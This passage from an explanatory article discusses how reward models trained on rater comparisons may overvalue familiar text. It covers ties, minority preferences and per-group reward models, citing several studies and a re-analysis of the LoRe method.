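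None of these experiments tested a correction for typicality. Ferrara and colleagues tested names, length and markdown, Shinoda and colleagues tested their five surface features, and Lamparth and colleagues focused on length. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality, but their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt rather than the labels or the reward model. The closest test of such a correction is in the earlier version of the compar:IA analysis, where adding predictability made no difference once the formula included length and readability.

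### Keeping disagreement

Developers can also preserve disagreement between raters instead of reducing it to one score, most simply by using ties. In the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, letting raters call ties lowered the familiar answer's share of the remaining choices from 54% to 52.5%. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer lowers the figure to 52%. The score difference in favour of familiarity is then 0.08, half of what it was without ties.

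Ties help when raters have no preference, but a single score can also hide strong preferences that conflict. If 30% of raters choose unusual stories over familiar ones 90% of the time, and the other 70% choose them 20% of the time, unusual stories receive 41% of all choices and score 0.36 lower than familiar ones. If the language model starts out writing both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, training divides the odds of an unusual story by about 38. The model then writes unusual stories less than 3% of the time, although 30% of raters strongly prefer them.

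A reward model could instead predict a distribution of scores for each story, which would show that raters are divided and not just mildly in favour of the familiar one. That information protects the minority only if developers use it. A model trained on the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by group size, still writes unusual stories only about 4% of the time. Developers could raise that to about 30% by training a separate model for each group and using each in proportion to its group's size. They could also let each user choose between the models.

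These methods don't correct a bias that all groups share. Ferrara and colleagues tested two of them on their three groups of 20 simulated raters. All three groups favoured women's names, but they disagreed about names that suggest a person's race. One method gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst, and it removed at most 18% of either bias. The other sorts raters into types by their votes and trains a model for each type. It put at least 54 of the 60 raters into one type and barely changed the preference for women's names. It reduced the racial bias only because one of its models had learned the opposite bias and partly cancelled it out.

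The preference for familiar text is probably more like one that raters share than one they disagree about, since the psychological effects appear in most groups of people. Modelling groups of raters separately could therefore preserve a minority's taste for unusual writing but still score stock phrases too highly for every group. It also can't show whether the minority likes novelty more or is just less influenced by familiarity, because both would produce the same votes.

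Apparent groups of raters may not reflect differences in taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) re-examined LoRe, a method that describes each rater's preferences as a mixture of a few shared ones. LoRe seemed to predict raters' choices with about 98% accuracy, but a formatting cue in the data revealed which answer each rater had preferred. Without the cue, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than an ordinary reward model that treats all raters alike. Developers building a model for people who like unusual writing should check that it still predicts those people's choices when both answers have the same formatting.
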